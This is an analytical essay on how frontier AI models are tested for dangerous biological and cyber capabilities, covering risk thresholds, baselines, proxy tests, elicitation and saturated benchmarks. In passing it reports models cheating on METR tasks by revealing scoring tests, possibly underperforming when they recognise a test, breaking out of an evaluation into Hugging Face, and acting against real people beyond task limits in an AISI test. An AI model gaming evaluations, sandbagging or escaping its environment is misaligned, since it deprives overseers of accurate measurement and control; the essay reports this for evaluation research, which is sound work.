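This vagueness has caused trouble as models have improved. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its account of the tests on Claude Opus 4.7 that its lower biological threshold was too loosely specified for it to be confident whether a model had passed. It thought that "many models already" gave significant help on a literal reading of the higher threshold. Anthropic rejected that reading as remote from the risks its policy was meant to address, and expected to revise the wording. It may well be right about the risks, but it was interpreting the threshold after its models had arguably met it, which writing thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent.

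### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons and decided that the evidence was too thin to support a figure. Cyber analysts can compare their guesses with breach reports and records of known software flaws, whereas biology experts can estimate how likely an imaginary novice would be to complete each stage of an attack but have almost nothing to check those estimates against. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted in modern times, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

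The available tests cover the stages unevenly. Models now score near the ceiling on questions about planning, and recent ones outscore experts on a test of practical virology problems. There is far less evidence about acquiring materials, producing a usable weapon and releasing it, where the obstacles are largely physical or depend on skills learned by practice. These obstacles may be shrinking as AI systems begin to design proteins, operate laboratory equipment and guide researchers at the bench. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the obstacles as only temporary protection.

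Experiments on whole attack plans have given mixed results. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, found no statistically significant difference between plans made with language models and plans made with the internet alone. In Anthropic's later trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as those without it. The ratio was 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling the company had set as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial as a test and performed below its ability.

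Anterola and colleagues describe what a numerical threshold would look like. Experts would estimate a model's effect on each stage, with ranges for their uncertainty, and analysts would run many simulations to combine the estimates. The threshold might be a doubling of the overall chance of success at the 90th percentile of those simulations, with the gain concentrated in the stages that now stop attackers. The expert estimates for those stages do not yet exist. Leaving the number out is more useful than inventing one, because evaluators can then see which measurement is missing.

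### Dangerous compared with what?

All of these calculations subtract a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Anterola and colleagues compare each model with a world without AI. They follow *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), in which analysts first estimate the risk in that world from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. A company can also compare its new model with models that are already available.

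In the invented example above, a model raised the success rate of an attack from 1 to 4 percent and added $1.2 billion of harm. Suppose a rival's model has already raised the rate to 3.5 percent. Measured against that rival, the new model adds only half a percentage point, or $200 million, and passes easily. Six models released one after another could each add half a point and pass, and together they would add the full $1.2 billion.

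Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows undetected. They point out that established safety-critical industries mostly use a stable baseline to judge the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas AI developers use several baselines. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers' policies also do not consistently specify which baseline applies. In the policy versions that the Frontier Model Forum compared in May 2025, OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic's was the online resources available in 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was currently available.

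A good argument for comparing a model with what already exists is that withholding it prevents little harm if anyone can easily get the same help elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download, and recommends lighter checks for those well behind the leading closed models. It also acknowledges that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

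The argument is weakest for the same downloadable models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects any rule that justifies one release of weights by comparing it with the previous one. A company that compares itself with rivals may also wrongly conclude that it can lower its own safeguards without increasing the risk. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will.

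A baseline from a fixed year avoids these problems but becomes less realistic as the world changes. By 2030, no attacker will be limited to "the tools of 2021." For a decision about one release, the current baseline better shows what the release would change. It cannot show how much danger AI has added in total, so a company that uses it also needs a fixed baseline and a limit on the total. Neither baseline is needed for some dangers, such as people losing control of an AI system, because there is no risk without AI to subtract.

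### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Companies already make this decision whenever they release a model, even if they never state a limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reported that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. It argues that regulators should in principle set one through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in other high-risk industries. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, since a company earns the revenue while much of the possible harm falls on people who are not its customers.

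Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, compare AI with food and medicines, whose manufacturers are not the sole judges of safety. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds and check whether models have crossed them. They argue that industry-wide bodies cannot fill this role because these bodies get nearly all their funding from the leading developers.

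A regulator with the authority to set a limit on risk would still have to decide what that limit should be. Most existing regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Some regulators also set disproportionately stricter limits for larger accidents. For example, the Dutch limit for nuclear plants requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely.

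The alternative is to weigh the harms and benefits of AI directly. Shipping regulators have tried something similar, using company revenue to measure benefits. Revenue would work badly for AI because it may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. People would also still disagree about how cautious to be when both the harms and the benefits are uncertain, and AI experts have no special authority to settle that.

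Nuclear regulators can set limits for the people who live near a plant, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm people anywhere. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold for AI may have to count harm worldwide. A government that set such a threshold would be accepting risk on behalf of many people in other countries who had no say in the decision.

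## Building a test that stands in for the danger

A company may decide that its model must not be able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The most direct test would be to give a novice the model and a laboratory and see whether he succeeds. Nobody can run that test, because it would be a crime and might produce a weapon. Similarly, the surest way to learn whether a model can shut down an electricity company is to let it try, but that could cut off power to everyone connected to the grid.

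Evaluators therefore use proxy tests, which replace the dangerous task with a safe or cheap one. Scientists in other fields routinely do the same. Batalis (2026), a biochemist, writes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that experiments can rarely measure the thing of interest directly. For example, a drug may kill cancer cells in a dish but fail in an animal because it never reaches the tumour. The dish experiment may have been sound, but it couldn't support a claim about animals. Batalis wants people to ask what each AI evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports.

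### Four kinds of proxy

A model passes a capability test by succeeding at the task, so a pass is the worrying result. What either result implies depends on how closely the task resembles the danger, and tests that resemble it more closely usually cost more.

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test because, once experts have written the questions, a computer can put them to every new model and score most of the answers. But a multiple-choice score may overstate how much a model would help someone planning an attack, who has no list of options to choose from. Batalis illustrates the difference by asking readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail at the first task will manage the second.

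Short tasks require the model to do something, such as write working code or find a mistake in a laboratory procedure. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, includes ExploitBench. This test gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether the model can build a complete attack from it. A real attacker would also have to find a flaw and reach the vulnerable machine. Biology tests also leave out part of the real task. Evaluators can insert errors into published procedures and ask a model to spot them, but a novice with a failed experiment may not know what went wrong or what to tell the model.

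End-to-end simulations require a model to complete a whole sequence of steps without help. In cybersecurity, evaluators let the model attack a cyber range, an imitation of a company's network that takes months to build well. This tests whether the model can plan, recover from mistakes and use what it learns at one step in the next.

Trials with people measure uplift by comparing a group that has the model with one that does not. They are the slowest and most expensive of the four kinds of test, but the only kind that includes a person who has to follow the model's advice.

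| Proxy | Cost | Realism | What a fail suggests | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low after the questions are written | Low | The model lacks some of the necessary knowledge | The model has knowledge that could be useful, but may be unable to apply or teach it |
| Short task | Low to moderate | Moderate for one step | The model would probably get stuck at this step | The model can do this step when someone else has set it up |
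| End-to-end simulation | Months of building, then often cheap to run | High for the steps it includes | The model can't yet complete such an attack alone, though it may help a skilled person | The model could probably attack real targets that resemble the simulation |
| Trial with people | Months of work and many participants | Highest, but with the most dangerous steps left out | The model gives little help to people like the participants, if the trial was large enough to show it | The model gives real help with the work tested |

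A failed test is reassuring only if the danger requires the tested skill and the model performed as well as it could. The second condition depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. Bean, Hafner and colleagues note in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that a model may appear incapable of a wide range of other tasks just because it is bad at producing a required data format.

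If a model passes an easy test, this shows only that the test can no longer rule out the danger. The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes one developer calling certain hacking puzzles "effective rule-out evaluations" because a model that lacks the skills to solve them would be unlikely to help experts or carry out operations alone. That is a good reason to be reassured when a model fails the puzzles, but not when it solves them. The post mainly criticizes companies for publishing results that often look strong, especially in biology and cyber, usually without explaining why these results indicate safety.

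*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions that connect their tests to their conclusions. This matters most for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, if a company argues that its model can't assist an attack because it failed a set of virology questions, the company should also have to argue that an attacker would need the answers.

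### Whether the test measures what it claims to

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, since nobody can observe intelligence or extroversion directly. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Someone who solves sudoku puzzles faster than most chief executives is good at sudoku, but not necessarily more intelligent than they are. In a review of more than 400 AI benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that about half the papers did not clearly define what their benchmarks were meant to measure.

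*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this idea to company policies by treating a safety framework as a measurement model, a method of inferring something unobservable from what can be observed. Courts do this when they use a person's criminal record to estimate the risk of reoffending. A company using a safety framework infers the risk of catastrophe from test results and from how it uses its model, then assigns the model to a safety level. The assignment is valid if the levels track the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would reach the same one. It can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilograms too high.

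She identifies six problems in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023:

1. Several models that are each below the danger level may exceed it together.
2. The definition of a catastrophe covers only devastation "directly caused" by a model, so it omits models that contribute through a longer chain of events.
3. The open-ended description of the safety levels leaves their meaning uncertain.
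4. The policy gives numerical thresholds without a rigorous justification.
5. Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour, has inherent limits as evidence.
6. Nothing holds a developer to account if it wrongly classifies a dangerous model as safe.

Anthropic has since replaced that version, but better wording would not solve the first problem, which is that an evaluator who tests one model at a time can't see what an attacker could do with two. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, though she doubts that simulations would reflect the real world well enough to be the only safeguard. The sixth problem would remain even with a valid test, because a company could lose nothing by misreading the result.

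Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) advises on how to make tests valid. It covers tests of propensity (what a model tends to do when someone asks it for something), which it explicitly distinguishes from tests of specific capabilities, but much of the advice applies to both. Its clearest example is the refusal rate, a common safety score. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. The score accurately measures reluctance to answer, which is a poor stand-in for safety.

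Anthropic also objects to judging a model on a single question, because people who want harmful help often approach it gradually. In an example from Business Standard, a user sets up a romance scam by asking how to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless alone. Anthropic therefore has a second model play the user and respond to the answers, and fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. Capability tests built from question sets also judge one answer at a time, so they can miss how useful a model would be as a weapons adviser over weeks of conversation.

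The rest of the advice is mostly good experimental practice. Developers should define what they want to measure before choosing a score, involve subject experts as well as engineers, and report how uncertain their results are. They should also compare automatic graders with human ones, since an AI grader may mark an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning.

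Where a test is supposed to predict ordinary behaviour, developers can check it against real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well because they knew they were being tested. Models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models even though they didn't give the true rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

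Evaluators cannot check a biological weapons test against real cases, because there are none, so they have to make the test itself more like the danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests make AI-assisted biological attacks look plausible without giving strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon. Sceptics think physical work is the main obstacle, and Epoch AI expects that only trials in which people do that work could answer them.

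### Designing backwards from the hardest safe test

Developers often begin with an easy test and write a harder one when models pass it. This saves money while models are weak, but the difficulty of each new test then depends on the latest model instead of the capability threshold. Eventually a model may pass every test that exists. Some people will find that alarming, and others will correctly point out that the tests were still much easier than building a weapon. The company then has to decide, without agreed evidence, whether to bear the cost of safeguards or a delay.

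Karnofsky proposes starting with what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could in principle run and use for important decisions. For the weapons threshold, organisers might choose a harmless project about as hard as making such a weapon and see whether an amateur can finish it using only the model for guidance. The test would be slow and expensive, but a pass would be about the strongest evidence a safe test can give that a model is close to the threshold.

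Evaluators would then design simpler tests based on the limit evaluation. They might find a stage that every participant must complete and write a test of the knowledge it requires. A model that fails this test would very probably fail the limit evaluation too, so there is no need to run the full evaluation. If the model passes, the company should move on to something harder. This gives the simpler tests a defined meaning, which they lack when evaluators write them one after another. The company can also fall back on the limit evaluation if models improve so quickly that they pass all the simpler tests at once.

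Working backwards also raises the hardest disagreements early. People would have to settle which harmless task is as difficult as the dangerous one, who counts as an amateur, and whether one success in twenty is too many.

However, a limit evaluation is still a proxy. It leaves out any steps the organisers consider illegal or too dangerous, and those may be the steps that stop real attackers. Designing one also takes time and expert labour, which a company may be reluctant to pay for while its models still fail the easy tests. If the company waits until its models pass, it may not have time to organise a trial lasting several months.

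### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

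Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

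The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to the models completed all three (5.2 percent of that group), as did five people without access (6.6 percent).

The models may still have helped, because so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with the models and 19 percent without. Given the actual rate in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

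A later statistical analysis combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, and the high end would mean that AI more than doubled it. Anthropic treated a doubling as a warning sign in its own trials with written protocols. A company applying that rule here could not have determined from the trial whether the models were above or below the threshold.

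The groups differed more consistently in partial progress. The group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, which a count of finished viruses doesn't show.

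Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But some participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have, since 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image.

The trial falls short as a limit evaluation for a biological weapon. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, they did the stages as separate exercises, and the DNA task was easier than the real work. But in other ways they had a harder time than a real attacker would, because they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

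Such a trial also goes out of date quickly. Participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, developers had replaced the models used for most of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

Anthropic has run a different sort of trial with experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Graders estimated that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of 16 people who worked on a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.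 thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach the higher biological threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have reached it.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Cybersecurity evaluators can build more realistic tests, because an attack on an imitation network uses much of the same software as an attack on a real one. The 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues proposed as a trigger for stronger safeguards takes place in "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the range. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

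AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. They spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The table gives the results AISI published on 1 December, with times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

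| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every run it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

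Several features of the range made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. No human defenders were watching, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the range, warned that the results do not prove that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

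In other respects the test may have understated the danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Centre thinks the imitation network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Nobody can say whether the errors that understate the danger cancel out those that overstate it. Still, the result applies directly enough to companies with weak, unmonitored networks for them to act on it.

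The completion rate was zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 percent for the next model in the table, so it gave no warning. The zero did not show whether the older model had nearly succeeded or made no progress. To get a warning, evaluators have to score the steps along the way, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory.

### When every model passes

A test is saturated when all the models being compared score at or near the maximum. It can then no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, or a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. The Zero Energy range can't show how far GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities go beyond it, but it is still useful for testing weaker models.

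Question sets have saturated quickly too. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer even with a web search, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79 percent that human experts scored with internet access. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported these figures in early 2025. Companies had implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing their models, and researchers were already warning that this argument would soon fail.

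A test can also have too few hard tasks to measure strong models accurately, even before they pass all of it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five would take a person 16 hours or longer. Suppose a model completes four of those five. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 50 percent would complete at least four about 19 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 80 percent would complete fewer than four about 26 percent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for one rate over the other, even though a model that reliably does two days' work alone may be much more dangerous than one that fails half the time.

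More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. Someone has to design each one, check that it is solvable, and recruit skilled people to attempt it so that models can be compared with human completion times. A 16-hour task takes each person two working days, and developers may release a new model before the work is finished. If evaluators wait for the old suite to saturate before starting on the next, they will lack a suite that can measure the most capable models when those models arrive.

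Another response is to test whether the safeguards would prevent harm, instead of whether the model can do it. In a control evaluation, evaluators assume that the model will try to defeat the safeguards. People play the part of the model and look for strategies, and the evaluators then test whether the model could carry them out. Control evaluations can still produce useful results after every capability test has saturated. They also require the company to accept that the model is dangerous and that its safety now depends on the safeguards.

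### The test environment is also a guess

Evaluators have to decide what the model can reach during the test and how to stop it from reaching anything else. Both decisions rest on an estimate of its abilities, and OpenAI's estimate was too low before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that OpenAI reported the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and had tried to get information related to it.

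A cyber evaluation like OpenAI's tests whether a model can break into well-defended systems. The people running it can't safely assume the model will fail, so they have to build isolation that can contain a model that succeeds, and preferably one that does better than anyone expects.

The break-in also matters for validity, because a model that gets the answers or the scoring method can pass without the skill the test was written to measure. Its score then doesn't measure that skill, although the way it got the score may reveal a more dangerous one. Evaluators therefore need to examine what the model did as well as whether it succeeded. They also need to watch while the test is running, because the damage may already have happened by the time someone reads the score.

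Other organisations besides OpenAI have misjudged this. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access.

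These precautions make the tests less realistic. A model in a sealed environment can't look up a recently discovered flaw or download a tool, as an attacker's model could. If the sealed model fails, evaluators don't know whether it lacks the ability or just needed internet access. They can give it a copy of the websites and tools they think it would need, but this brings back the original difficulty of guessing what a more capable model would find useful.

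## Finding out what a model can do at its best

A model that failed a test might have passed with internet access, clearer instructions, more time or some extra training. A success is much harder to dismiss, because a model that has built a working attack can build at least that one.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue from this asymmetry that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw, in one benchmark. When researchers on a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent of the flaws in a single attempt and all of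 them when given several attempts.

Testing each part of a task separately can still underestimate what a model can do. Models can pick up skills from the text they read while working, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails the test for every part might still learn enough during the full task to complete it.

How much it matters if evaluators underestimate what a model can do depends on the danger. To assess misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than attackers will, not find its full ability. They can probably outdo amateurs, especially if the company gives them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and lets them train it further. They are much less likely to outdo a state intelligence service or anyone who has stolen the weights. If the worry is that a model will act against its developers' wishes, the relevant limit is the most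 the model can do through its own efforts, which may be more than any evaluator found.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, but it is evidence, and its strength depends partly on how many times the evaluators tried. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing an attack on each independent run. It would fail all of its first ten runs about 60 percent of the time, and evaluators would then report a score of zero. An attacker who ran it a hundred times would have a 99 percent chance of at least one success. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of success on each run is below 5 percent, evaluators would need 59 runs without a success.

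Success on a test can also be misleading. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that if a task is precise enough for a benchmark, developers can also train models on very similar tasks. A model may then do better on the benchmark than on the messier job the benchmark is meant to represent.

### Ways to draw out more

The simplest form of elicitation is finding out why the model failed and removing the obstacle. Agents often stop because they refuse a request, meet a CAPTCHA or run into broken software, none of which has much to do with the ability under test. Evaluators can reword the prompt, repair the software or have a person step in.

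Evaluators can also change the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, returns the results and prompts it to continue. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions for general-purpose assistants. One let the model alternate between thinking and acting, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one made the model write a complete plan first. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds when runs spoilt by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. Some of the difference may come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold had a different set. But no scaffold was best for every model, so evaluators who tune one for this year's model may underestimate next year's.

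Another method is to let the model work for longer. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens it may use, partly to save money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these caps for six models and also let the models submit more than one answer. The table gives the average gains in points. The gains overlap, so they cannot be added together.

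| Test | Usual token budget | Largest budget tried | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
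| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure is shaky because it comes from only 12 problems. The HealthBench row shows that a plateau in scores is not necessarily an upper bound. Scores hardly moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold, but they rose by 14 points when models could answer again.

Repeated attempts help most when the model gets feedback on which ones worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't. Even the 9 points may overstate the model's ability, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any answer in it was correct, and a user might not know which one to trust. Hackers often get feedback at once because they can see whether an attack got them into the machine, while someone growing a virus may wait days for an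 unclear result.

The most powerful method is further training. Evaluators can train away a model's refusals, or train it on worked examples of the task. Training on examples requires correct ones, so it can't draw out an ability that no human has. For example, nobody can demonstrate how to find a type of software flaw that is still unknown.

Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that later models might need less of this help, though they called the prediction very uncertain. So far it has not held up well. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a better scaffold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones.

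### How a finished model gains ability

Customers and evaluators can still use all of these methods after a model's release, so people may learn to do more with a model even if its weights never change after the test. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5 percent to 71 percent without any change to the model itself.

The token budget may be the easiest thing to change. AISI estimated that, at an 80 percent success rate, the leading models could complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours long with 50 million. Small budgets cut off the longest tasks first, because an hour of skilled human work takes an agent millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. As tokens get cheaper, criminals may become able to afford a budget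 that only a government could afford when the model was released.

Users build better scaffolds and connect models to new tools. If the weights are public or stolen, other people can apply training methods that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. A retest might reveal the danger, but the developer could not recall the weights.

The size of these gains is hard to predict. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some tasks performance differed much more between good and poor elicitation than between successive versions of a model. A company that retests only when it has a new model could therefore miss larger gains from better elicitation.

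### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got many of its successes by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, whereas evaluators normally worry that a failure hides an ability. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

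METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It therefore had to decide whether to count cheating runs as successes or failures.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
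| Successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by permitted means, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model can cheat on a task that it could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success measures what the model achieved by any means. An attacker may well care about that, but can't expect a real target to have the same loophole as METR's test. Discarding the runs that involved cheating assumes that the remaining runs are representative, and for several of the long tasks none remained.

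More analysis of the same runs can't settle which rule is right, because the runs don't show what the model would have done without the loophole. METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, perhaps with different prompts, which it thinks can affect how often a model cheats. Until then, the two extreme rules give a rough range. The estimate should fall between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270 hours, no matter which of the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly.

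METR considers none of the three numbers robust. By its standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that this model did not depart far from the trend, which testing is partly meant to check.

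### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested because a question is phrased like an exam or a scenario is too neat to be real. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters if the model then hides what it can do, or behaves better because it thinks someone is watching, but it does not harm a capability test if the model tries equally hard anyway.

There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested. The model then cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions, but the effects on other tests were limited. Anthropic noted that the explanation might be innocent, because wondering about a test could be part of how the model spots misuse and would then happen in real use too.

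Estimates of how often models recognize tests depend heavily on the method. The usual method is to search the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports no sign of recognition in at least 93.9 percent of the outputs from each of six downloadable models on an honesty benchmark, and most of the remaining outputs had only weak or ambiguous signs. But models don't write down everything they could report. AISI also asked two Claude models, after each interaction, whether it had been a test. When asked, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent, but the share of tests that the models mentioned unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

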